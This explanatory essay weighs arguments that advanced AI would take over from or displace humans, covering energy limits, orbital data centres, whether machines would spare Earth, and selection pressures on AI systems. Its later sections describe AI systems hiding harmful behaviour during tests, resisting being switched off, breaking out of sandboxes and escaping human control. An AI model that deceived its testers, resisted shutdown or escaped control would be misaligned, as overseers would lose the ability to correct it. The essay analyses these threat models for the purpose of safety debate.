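Generating electricity from sunlight that already falls on the ground adds less heat than fusion does, because most of that sunlight would have become heat anyway. Suppose a square metre of farmland receives 200 watts on average, reflects 40 and turns 160 into heat. A solar panel in the same place reflects only 20. It turns 40 watts into electricity, which becomes heat in a data centre, and the other 140 into heat on the spot. The total is 180 watts of heat, 20 more than the farmland produced. A fusion plant supplying the same 40 watts of electricity would add at least 40 watts of heat, and probably more because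 of its own losses.

The advantage disappears on bright sand. If the sand reflects 80 of the 200 watts, the same panel adds 60 watts of heat, more than the electricity it supplies. Bardi expects machines to put their panels in deserts.

Solar panels on the ground, at 10 watts per square metre, would also need 120 million square kilometres, or about four fifths of all land, to generate power equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Packing the panels edge to edge might raise the yield to 40 watts per square metre, but they would still cover an area the size of Africa. Machines that stayed on Earth and kept growing would therefore either heat the planet or cover much of its land with panels.

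The machines might keep running at temperatures that would kill people. Van Berkel quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI chips can run at 370 kelvin, or 97°C. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI might use the oceans as coolant until they boiled away. The heat would kill people living beside the oceans long before then. Boiling them away would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, so machines that released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun would need about a thousand years, even if none of that heat escaped into space.

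### The way into space starts on Earth

Machines that moved to space could avoid these limits, but getting there would at first increase the demand on the planet.

Musk assumes that a one-tonne satellite can supply 100 kilowatts of computing. Putting 55 gigawatts into orbit would then take 550,000 tonnes of satellites. Van Berkel assumes that a future version of SpaceX's Starship rocket will carry roughly 200 tonnes per flight, which would mean about 2,750 launches. The real number could be much higher, since SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites supply only about 50 kilowatts per tonne.

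Satellites in low orbit last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, so if a million were in orbit, about 550 would come down every day. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the American agency NOAA in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year. The aluminium turned into fine particles that changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by up to 1.5°C. If each of the million satellites weighed 2 tonnes, 400,000 tonnes would burn up each year, 40 times as much as in the simulation.

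These effects would shrink if machines learned to mine asteroids and build their satellites there. Nobody has built a factory in space that can supply itself, and until somebody does, more machines in space will mean more mines and chip factories on Earth.

### Data centres in orbit

In 2025 and 2026, several companies planned to put data centres in orbit, which was a small practical test of the niche claim. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) lists some of the attractions, including almost continuous sunlight and freedom from disputes on the ground about power, water and permits.

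In October 2025 Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. In February 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. The regulator has accepted the application for review, according to a notice cited in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) reports that Google plans to launch satellites with AI chips as early as 2027 and that China's Adaspace has similar ideas. *When to compute in space* (2025) names two more companies, Starcloud and Axiom Space.

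Companies have tested orbital data centres only on a small scale. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), an engineering study, uses 1 megawatt as its reference size. Data centres on the ground together use 55,000 times as much power.

The cost of launching satellites may not be the main obstacle. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), the paper behind Google's project, estimates that power in orbit would cost about as much as power on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram. Van Berkel calculates that launching 1 GW of computing at that price would cost about $2 billion. Building a 1 GW data centre on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion. Cooling also looks manageable. A satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, but a radiator at 97°C with 38 square metres of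 surface, counting both sides, could shed 40 kilowatts.

Van Berkel thinks training the largest models will be the hard part of computing in orbit, because thousands of computers have to exchange results constantly. He compares 8,000 racks in a building with 8,000 satellites linked by lasers. If each rack had only one link to the rest, half the racks could send data to the other half along 4,000 paths at once. Satellites arranged in a cube would have 400 paths (8,000^⅔), and satellites in a flat sheet would have about 89. Real racks have many links each, so the actual gap is wider. He concludes that answering users' questions from orbit may be practical, but that training the largest models there is unlikely to compete with training them on the ground.

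This gives the niche claim some support, since space does seem to suit some kinds of machine. But the companies want orbital data centres in addition to those on the ground, whose electricity use the IEA still expects to double by 2030. People are also making these decisions for commercial reasons, so the plans reflect costs and are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would choose.

### The price of a little sunlight

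Suppose the machines spread through the solar system and collect most of the Sun's light. They could do this with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The Earth would freeze in the panels' shade unless the machines let some light through.

It would not need much. The Earth catches a disc of sunlight with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

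πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,370 km / 299,000,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some optimists conclude that a superintelligence would leave us our sunlight because it would hardly notice the loss.

Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 with a comparison, which a commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats. The same share of a $100 billion fortune would be $45, but a stranger who writes to the fortune's owner asking for $45 will probably get no reply. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point with a pile of 41 stones. You could easily keep one in your house, but you don't because you have no reason to.

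Machines that collected sunlight with panels around the Sun would also need some effort to let light reach the Earth. A panel at half the Earth's distance from the Sun orbits in about 129 days, so a gap between panels there would soon drift out of line with the Earth. The panels would also give off heat, which could cook the Earth if the machines did not aim it elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's reply defeats the argument that machines will leave us alone because space is so big. Sparing the Earth might take only a tiny fraction of a machine's resources, and the machine could still decide it wasn't worth doing. But the reply doesn't show that a machine would have no reason to spare the Earth, and the better optimists think it might have a slight one.

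### How much concern would be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that machines might spare humans in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares. He estimates that sparing humans would use between a billionth and a trillionth of a machine civilisation's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. He thinks an advanced AI's preferences will probably be messy too, so it is hard to be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that made it.

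Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a similar estimate of how much machines would lose by sparing the Earth. Greenblatt thinks the main loss would be time, since machines that kept the Earth fit for humans would have to build more slowly at first. He expects the delay to be less than a month, and very probably less than a year. A machine with ten billion years of expansion ahead of it would lose about one part in ten billion by starting a year late.

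Soares suggests that a machine would also burn the biosphere for fuel. The gain would be small, because burning all the living matter on Earth would release about 2 × 10²² joules, roughly the energy the Earth absorbs from sunlight in two days.

These estimates depend on how much the machines value the distant future. Sparing the Earth would mean giving up very little compared with everything they might own one day, but at the start the Earth is all they have. A machine that cared mostly about the next ten years would see a year's delay as a major loss. The machines would have to decide whether to spare us at the start, when sparing us would require the largest sacrifice.

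Competition has a similar effect. Suppose two machine economies of equal size both double every month, and one pauses for a month to keep the climate safe for people. It ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Together they lose almost nothing in the long run, but the one that paused loses a great deal to its rival. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

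The kind of concern the machine has for humans also matters. Suppose it values all the resources it could ever own at 1, and adds a bonus of one millionth if humans survive. Sparing them means giving up a billionth of the resources' value, so it spares them. Now suppose it has no such bonus, but values a kilogram of happy humans half as much as a kilogram of computer chips. It would then like humans much more, but would turn every kilogram it could into chips.

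Soares also worries that a machine with slight concern for humans might really care about something only roughly like humans. It might then rearrange our atoms into beings it liked better, if it could. He thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values. He also argues that a machine would want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence, and that killing them would be the easiest way. Another commenter replies that the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every human.

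How people have treated animals gives some support to both sides. Humans spent money to save the mountain gorilla, but they also built houses on the dunes where the Xerces blue butterfly lived. Christiano's argument seems stronger on how few resources machines would give up by sparing the Earth, but that helps only if future machines have the right kind of concern, and nobody knows whether they will.

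Greenblatt roughly estimates a 25 percent chance of human extinction if misaligned AIs took over. In the other 75 percent of cases he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is about half (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). These deaths include people killed during the takeover, when a slight wish to keep humans alive would have little influence compared with the wish to win. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because he argues that people would fight back if industry began to kill them.

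### Alive but powerless

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post from 2025, describes what might happen if slight concern were enough. It argues that training on human writing could give machines roughly the attitude people would have towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would want to save the octopuses from extinction if we could do so safely and with few resources, but we wouldn't give them half the world.

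Life under such machines might be comfortable. Farm animals and conquered peoples have suffered because they were useful to someone stronger. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to treat them badly. It could also give them excellent medicine and housing using very little of its resources.

But humans would have no say over nearly everything else, and this would never change. The post estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, and humans might get one star or less. People who wanted to become as capable as the machines would not have enough matter and energy to do so.

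One commenter doubts that machines would leave the Earth alone, because they would have to value humans within a narrow range. If they valued us slightly less, they would use our resources for something else and we would die out, and if they valued us slightly more, they would share some power with us. The range may be wider than that, since a machine that gave humans a weight anywhere between a billionth and, say, a tenth could keep them without giving them much influence.

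The machine would also decide what counted as preserving humans. By Greenblatt's estimates, preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machine's resources, and keeping people alive in a shelter would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. A machine that cared about us very slightly might choose whichever option needed the fewest resources, and boil the oceans after everyone had been sheltered or scanned.

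## The argument that machine evolution would replace biological life

According to the displacement argument, the machines that spread fastest will come to outnumber the rest, whatever their makers intended, and eventually leave no room for people. For example, a machine economy that pauses to keep the climate safe for people ends up smaller than a rival that doesn't pause. If machines also copy themselves, the rival leaves more copies, and after enough rounds of copying nearly all machines will descend from ones that never paused.

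### Butler's letter and *Erewhon*

Samuel Butler read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. In 1863 he wrote a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a local newspaper, The Press, under the name Cellarius. In it he treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He says the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He argues that people are themselves building the creature that will succeed them as rulers of the Earth.

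Butler also saw that machines could gain power without wanting anything. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. People keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and every improvement puts more people to work looking after machines. He thought it was only a question of time before the machines held "the real supremacy over the world".

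Butler's letter to The Press predicts that humans will survive, becoming to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and will live more comfortably than before. Machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and help produce their young. This would change only if machines developed reproductive organs of their own. Butler thought that was a long way off, but he noted that machines already helped to make other machines and that people were eager for more of this. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, humans were already slaves.

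Butler recalls in *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865. The novel, published in 1872, is about a country whose people destroyed most of their machines after reading a learned treatise against them. In *The Book of the Machines*, the chapter that introduces this treatise, its author says he fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine. They have come so far in a thousand years, he argues, while animals and plants have hardly changed. He therefore wants to destroy the most advanced machines while they are still harmless.

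The treatise also answers the objection that machines can't evolve because they can't reproduce. Red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, but nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines likewise reproduce with the help of people. This is a good answer, but it also implies that machines that need people to reproduce can't replace them, just as clover would soon die out if it drove its bumblebees to extinction.

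Butler may not have meant all of this seriously. He later hinted that the chapters on machines satirized the misuse of analogy, and told Darwin that their target was a work of theology.

### Moravec and Warwick

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA, much as carbon molecules may once have taken over from clay. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed that life began with clay crystals that copied their own pattern of flaws as they grew. In his theory, some crystals did better with carbon molecules attached, and those molecules gradually took over carrying the information until they could copy themselves without clay. People build machines because machines are useful to them, but machines that could maintain and improve themselves would no longer need people.

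Cairns-Smith's clay theory has never had much evidence, so it is a weak precedent. But Moravec's forecast doesn't depend on it. He later predicted that robot companies would outbid humans for matter, energy and space. If that happened, humans could lose everything without a war.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, was even more certain of the outcome. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would become more intelligent than humans and that people would then almost inevitably lose control. Companies would automate to save money, and arms races would push armies to give their weapons more independence. He also explained how machines could develop a will to survive even if they started without one. If machines modify themselves in many different ways, those that happen to acquire such a will are more likely to resist being switched off, and therefore more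 likely to remain.

Warwick's publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, but this did not happen. The reviewer John Durant objected that computers are no threat because "we use the machines; they don't use us". But on Butler's account, machines gain ground because people use them. The physiologists Medvedev and Aldasheva made the better objection that people could turn other machines against any that rebelled. This would work as long as enough machines did not rebel.

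### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks gives the most careful modern version of the argument. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will differ from one another, later systems will resemble earlier ones, and some will spread faster than others.
2. Natural selection will therefore act on AI systems, and competition between companies and countries may make it stronger than developers' efforts at safety.
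3. Under these conditions, selection favours selfish systems, which spread at the expense of humans.
4. AI systems will become better than humans at nearly everything.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish, and humans may lose control of their future.

Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. He applies it to an AI that pretends to be good until it is powerful enough to do as it likes, but also to one that takes over a task and leaves people without jobs, even if the AI doesn't know what a human is. By this standard, a washing machine that put laundresses out of work would count as selfish. It is easy to believe that selfish systems in this broad sense will spread, because many already have, but harder to show that the ones that spread will be the deceptive, power-seeking systems that could take control.

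### Do AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions?

The first premise says that AI systems meet Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, retention and differential fitness.

AI systems vary because banks, armies and hospitals want different things from them and adapt general models to their own needs. Hendrycks expects this variation to continue, partly because a group of different systems usually makes fewer mistakes than any one of them. A single system that took over the world before it had any rivals would not meet the condition of variation as easily, but he considers that scenario unlikely.

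Retention means that later systems resemble the ones before them. A developer may start from an existing model and train it further, or train a new model from scratch with the same design and much of the same data. A model may also learn by imitating another model's answers. Natural selection needs only some resemblance between one version and the next, so these methods can provide retention even though none of them is reproduction in the ordinary sense. Even if AI changed so fast that this year's systems had nothing in common with those of ten years ago, each version could still resemble the one before it.

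Differential fitness means that some systems spread faster than others, as popular models do. Hendrycks also gives a more exact version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which the trait itself must help cause the difference. For example, a chatbot with a cheerful greeting might spread only because its maker also sells the world's most popular phone. The greeting would then become common, but natural selection would not have favoured it.

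Web browsers show how the three conditions can work together outside biology. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to remove from computers, but people abandoned it for Google's Chrome, which was faster and worked with more websites. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Sherwin (2024), in *Pan-Evo*, goes further and finds selection among nonliving chemicals. Some molecules speed up the reaction that produces them, so they make more of themselves. If radiation changes one into a form that does this faster, the new form can outcompete the old one for raw materials.

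So there is little doubt that selection acts on AI systems. But car designs and musical genres also meet the conditions for selection, and nobody expects them to displace people. Hendrycks accepts that most evolving things are harmless, because they don't act on their own, can't exist without people, or don't compete with people. He thinks AI agents will eventually act on their own, be able to exist without people, and compete with them, but this doesn't follow from the fact that they evolve.

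### What competition selects

Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its AI agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but unlike the first, it can break the law when doing so would benefit the company.

Suppose the law-abiding agent earns its company 100 a month. The other agent earns the same, but one month in ten it also gets a chance to make 50 by fraud. With a 10 percent chance of a 200 fine, each fraud earns 50 − 20 = 30 on average, so the agent averages 103 a month. Companies that copy whichever agent earns more will spread the dishonest one, even if none of their managers likes fraud.

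If the chance of getting caught in the same example rises to 30 percent, each fraud is worth 50 − 60 = −10, and the agent that commits it earns 99. Selection then favours the honest agent. Competition favours fraud only in environments where it is profitable, and governments have some control over whether it is.

Deception is harder to remove, because developers can remove only the deception their tests detect. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that reduced their emissions when it detected a test, so the cars could pass without being clean. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 AI systems would harm their users for gain, and that 10 of these hide it during tests. If developers discard the 100 they catch, only 10 harmful systems remain, but all of them are good at hiding it. If developers then build the next generation from the surviving systems, the ability to hide may become more common.

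AI systems can also gain power without planning to. Managers will be slower to switch off an AI that runs their company's payroll, stock control and deliveries than one the company could easily do without. The AI that is harder to replace is therefore more likely to stay in use and serve as the model for its successors. An AI that begs its owner not to turn it off may have the same advantage, whether or not it feels anything.

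In war, the pressure to hand over control could be stronger. Hendrycks describes a government that is sure it will lose unless it gives its AI weapons more autonomy, as its enemy is doing. Doing so would carry a 10 percent chance of losing control of the weapons, but the government may prefer that risk to certain defeat. If the enemy runs the same risk, and the two risks are independent, there is a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one side loses control.

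Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and was much stronger but harder to understand. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned and sometimes discovered only after release. At each step, developers accepted a poorer understanding of their systems in return for better performance.

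This history supports his view that competition can outweigh a preference for systems people understand, but it doesn't show that the systems' conduct must also get worse. Anthropic's newer models were more capable than its older ones but broke out of test sandboxes far less often. Customers and governments also punish some kinds of bad behaviour, so competition can favour good conduct where people can observe it.

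### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Evolution also produces kindness. Vampire bats regurgitate blood to feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants spend their lives raising their mother's offspring. Hendrycks argues that most of the mechanisms behind such behaviour would make AI systems kind to one another rather than to us.

Bats that share blood benefit because the bat they feed may feed them on another night. Biologists call this direct reciprocity. A reputation for generosity can bring similar returns from strangers, which is indirect reciprocity. Both depend on others having something to give. AI systems could have much to offer one another, but if they surpassed humans at everything, they would gain little from our help or good opinion.

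Kin selection works through shared genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour helping a relative when

r × b > c

where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have an r of one half, so an animal that loses one offspring by helping its siblings must enable them to have more than two extra. Between an AI and a human, r is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

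Kin selection requires that those who receive help pass on the tendency to give it. Language models inherit a great deal from us by learning from human writing, but that does not make us pass on their tendency to help. A child whom a robot pulls from a river does not pass on the robot's tendency to rescue children. Grateful people might build more such robots, but then people would be doing the selecting, as they did when they bred dogs to be gentle.

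Groups can also evolve to cooperate because united groups defeat divided ones. Hendrycks doubts that this would help humans, since a group of AI systems might do better without slow human members. Cooperation within a group also often goes with hostility to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help other members of their troop but attack neighbouring troops without mercy.

His remaining candidate is moral reasoning. He thinks nobody should bet humanity's future on it, for much the same reasons that weaken the argument from moral truths.

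These arguments are good reasons to think that evolution would not produce kindness to humans by default. They are weaker while AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and permission to operate, because being useful and trustworthy is then one of the best ways for those systems to spread.

### What could counteract selection

Hendrycks doesn't think displacement is inevitable. He proposes using several safeguards together, because each has weaknesses that the others might cover. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous system in ten, and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only one in a thousand. But if dangerous systems use the same trick to get past all three, the combination still misses one in ten.

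Some of his proposals concern the AI systems themselves. Developers could give an AI an artificial conscience, a separate part that checks each action it considers and blocks harmful ones. They could also inspect the AI's internal workings for hidden plans, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. To keep an AI from taking one moral theory to extremes, they could have it simulate a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories. If people thought utilitarianism had a 40 percent chance of being correct, it would get 40 percent of the delegates, who would have to bargain with the rest.

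An honest AI would also be safer, but it could still be mistaken. In one survey, 94 percent of academics said they were in the top half of their field. Most of those who were wrong were probably not lying. An AI could likewise sincerely report that it believes a dangerous plan is safe.

Hendrycks suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems with different goals that would stop any one of them from seizing power, much as human groups have often joined forces against tyrants. The proposal develops a point that Medvedev and Aldasheva made against Warwick. It would fail if one system were stronger than all the others combined, or if the coalition turned against humans.

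He also considers making AI systems depend on people to spread. Corals give algae shelter and receive up to 90 percent of the organic material the algae make from sunlight, so a very unequal partnership can last. But the AI systems' dependence would be artificial, and an AI lineage that found a way around it would spread faster than the others.

Governments could regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aircraft. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent over about twenty years, but regulators learned many of their lessons from crashes, and Hendrycks wants AI rules to come before disasters. He also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make dangerous systems harder to remove. Above all, he urges companies and countries to cooperate so that they no longer have to compete by taking risks. By his argument, a safeguard that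 makes a system less competitive will disappear if rivals are free to leave it out.

### Why machine evolution could be fast

Biological evolution is slow partly because animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. A pianist may practise for thirty years, but her daughter still has to start with scales. If developers train a model to play the piano, every copy of it can play without further training.

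Useful changes can also pass between unrelated lines of machines. A bat can't acquire an eagle's eyesight, because bats and eagles can't interbreed. Bacteria are less limited, since they can pick up DNA from other species, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Software is even less limited. If one company finds a better way to give its agents memory and another finds a better way to train them, a third can use both as soon as it learns about them. If each change makes an agent 10 percent better at spreading and the effects multiply, an agent with both has a 21 percent advantage.

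Finally, engineers can design changes to software. Genetic mutations occur without regard to what an animal needs, and most that have any effect are harmful. An engineer who wants a faster program can find the slow part and rewrite it, and AI systems could increasingly do this work themselves. Sherwin points out that even random changes are less dangerous for software than for animals, because developers can test a huge number of copies and discard the bad ones.

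Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. One generation a minute for 80 years would be about 42 million, and a billion would require one every two and a half seconds. A computer might make copies at that speed, but selection also requires enough time for differences in performance to appear. A company may need weeks to find out which of two AI sales agents keeps its customers happier. Training a large new model can also take months, although developers can change its instructions and tools in minutes.

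Speed also helps people trying to keep machines safe. Engineers who can add a useful trait to every copy overnight can remove a dangerous one just as quickly, provided they can find it and they control the copies.

### From 1 percent to half the population

A simple equation shows how quickly selection can change a population. Let p₀ be the share of the population that belongs to a certain type at the start, and pₜ its share after t generations. Let w be the type's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves per generation divided by the number the others leave. Then

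pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = wᵗ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

Each side is the type's odds, meaning the ratio of its numbers to the rest of the population. Selection multiplies these odds by w each generation.

Suppose a type of AI agent starts at 1 percent of all agents and leaves 10 percent more copies than the others, so w is 1.1. Its odds at the start are 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 99. It reaches half the population when the odds are 1 to 1, so we need the t for which

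1.1ᵗ = 99

t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 4.595 / 0.0953 ≈ 48

It takes about 48 generations, or four years at one generation a month. An inherited human trait with the same advantage would need about 1,200 years, at 25 years per generation.

The early part of this change is easy to miss. The new agents grow from 1 percent of the total to about 9 percent in the first two years, then to half in the next two. Another four years would take them to about 99 percent.

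The size of the advantage matters as much as the length of a generation. If companies copied agents in proportion to their earnings, the fraudulent agent that earned 103 instead of 100 would have a 3 percent advantage. At one generation a month, it would need about 13 years to grow from 1 percent to half of the population. If better audits then gave it a 10 percent disadvantage, it would fall back to 1 percent in about 44 generations.

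### A falling share is not a falling number

The equation gives a type's share of a population, but not the population's size. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 81 million machines, so machines are 1 percent of the total. The number of people stays constant unless machines crowd them out, and machines leave 10 percent more copies each month than people would. The table compares two cases. In the first, machines have their own supplies. In the second, people and machines need the same limited supplies, which can support only 8.08 billion in total, so each added machine takes the place of one person.

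| Time | Machines' share | People, with separate supplies | People, with shared supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 2 years | 9% | 8 billion | 7.3 billion |
| 4 years | 49% | 8 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 6 years | 91% | 8 billion | 760 million |
| 8 years | 99% | 8 billion | 84 million |

The machines' share rises in exactly the same way in both cases. Nobody dies if the supplies are separate, but 99 percent of people disappear if they are shared. Knowing that machines are spreading faster than people is therefore not enough to predict which outcome will happen.

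Writers on machine evolution often overlook this difference. Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will be fitter than humans is a reason to expect them to become a larger part of the world. It is a weaker reason to expect fewer humans, though the word "fitter" can make the two outcomes sound the same.

Evolution can also lead to separation. Sherwin thinks that humans and the machines that house AI might split into very different environments, much as one species can split into two, and that harm to humans might then be minimal. He says this depends on both humans and AI behaving intelligently. Competition sometimes pushes species apart, because individuals that avoid a crowded resource do better. But if machines could easily take a resource from humans, they would gain little by avoiding it, and humans would face most of the pressure to move.

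### What replacement also requires

Machines can reduce the number of humans by outgrowing them only if the two share some limit, such as land, energy or a tolerable climate. The machines' total effect must also be large enough to break the coexistence condition in the competition equations. Machines could kill people in other ways, such as in a war, but that would need an explanation other than faster copying.

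The machines must also be able to sustain themselves without people. Software spreads quickly only while there are computers for it to run on. If a program started on one computer and doubled its copies every hour, it could fill ten million computers within a day. After that, it would have to push out other programs, its first competitors, or wait for new computers. To keep growing, it would need more chips and electricity, which would require mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations, as well as machines to repair them all.

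Butler wrote in 1863 that machines depend on people and would be as badly off without them as people would be without animals, or worse. Hendrycks expects this dependence to end because AI systems will take over more and more tasks until nothing really depends on people.

Finally, the argument requires that people have lost effective control over how machines spread. Yeast can double its numbers in a couple of hours, but bakers have used it for thousands of years without any danger of being replaced by it, because they decide how much to grow and then kill it by baking. Rabbits breed far more slowly, but after a landowner released about two dozen in Australia in 1859, they spread across much of the continent and ruined huge areas of farmland because nobody could stop them. Hendrycks fears that AI systems will come to act like an invasive species.

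Boudry and Friederich object that people still choose which AI systems to copy, so today's AI is shaped more by human choice than by natural selection. Hendrycks doesn't find this distinction very useful. If a company has to copy its most profitable agent or go bankrupt, competition largely determines the choice. But the company still has no reason to copy an agent that locks it out of its own computers. Competition can force people to accept agents they would rather not use, but agents that spread against everyone's wishes would need some further way to escape control.

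## Who controls the reproduction of AI systems?

A premise of the displacement argument is that selection among machines will favour selfish ones. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that this depends on who does the selecting. They compare AI systems to dogs, whose breeding people control.

### Competition can produce gentle animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Dogs meet them too, and many breeds have become meek and obedient.

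Even fierce competition to reproduce can make animals tamer when humans choose which ones breed. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. His team let only about 5 percent of the males and 20 percent of the females have cubs. By the tenth generation, 18 percent of the cubs whined for human attention and licked people's hands, and by the twentieth, 35 percent did.

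Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premises require only that some types spread faster than others, which happens on a fox farm as well as in the wild. But his prediction of selfish AI relies on what usually evolves in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside because it matters little in biological theory, but the foxes show that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

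Biologists usually call a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have been more domesticated than cats, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. OpenAI, for example, chose to build GPT-5 as the successor to GPT-4.

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous if the people who control its reproduction want it to be. Some breeders have produced aggressive dogs on purpose, and an army could control every copy of an AI weapon while selecting the most lethal versions.

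### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich make the difference more precise with a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Wild rabbits are close to the textbook case of Darwinian evolution, while musical instruments are far from it because their makers plan changes and borrow ideas from one another.

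These are the dimensions on which AI development differs most from the textbook case:

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Can be exact |
| New variation | Random and mostly small | Often designed, and sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
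| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Godfrey-Smith's other dimensions include whether specialized cells, such as eggs and sperm, handle reproduction, how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck, and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. A population can improve step by step when small changes in a trait make small differences to fitness, but it may get stuck if most small changes are disastrous.

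Copying can be too accurate for evolution to occur. When a cell copies its DNA, it initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, or about 30,000 errors in the 3 billion letters of a human genome. Proofreading and repair reduce this to less than one error per copy of the genome. A computer can check that a copied file is identical to the original, so there are no differences for selection to act on unless a person or program introduces them.

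*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found that evolution could stop if models controlled their own copying. In its experiments, language models reproduced with inherited variation inside a closed environment that ran and trained them, much as a host cell copies a virus. A model that copied its own parameters benefited from accurate copying and could switch off its mutations, after which its descendants were identical and stopped evolving. Models could also reproduce by teaching a successor, but this took a lot of resources and lost much of what the parent knew.

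Boudry and Friederich also think natural selection weakens when lineages borrow heavily from one another. This argument is less convincing, since bacteria borrow genes and still evolve quickly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that an AI might similarly find the code it needs on the internet instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. Borrowing makes lineages harder to trace, but it can also spread a harmful trait faster.

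Boudry and Friederich's most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Agents can design the changes, choose among the results, or both, and they think the choosing matters more. For example, a breeder who breeds only the tame foxes will end up with a tame population even if every change is random.

### When domesticated AI goes feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems to evolve the traits that Hendrycks fears, including resistance to being switched off, if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

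Somebody might deliberately let AI systems reproduce on their own. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army that wants to breed the ultimate soldier. It puts millions of robots in a walled jungle to fight over a factory, and the winners use its 3-D printers to make more of their kind. AI systems might also escape by accident, much as domesticated animals and plants can go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral species, says that domestication can make a species less able to thrive in the wild. Many species have returned to the wild anyway.

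AI that went feral might stay docile for a while. A reader commenting on Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* observes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they inherit traits that earlier breeders selected. Viruses are a less comforting precedent. According to a leading theory, which bturtel applies to AI in *Darwin's LLMs*, viruses began as genetic elements that cells used as tools, then became parasites after mutations let them move between cells.

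Boudry and Friederich add that feral AI might not evolve blindly, because a superintelligence would have little reason to leave its descendants to chance and might plan them. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar process, "agent-directed evolution", in which AI agents themselves control where the search for improvements goes. The paper distinguishes this from selection among existing systems and from the inheritance of learned improvements.

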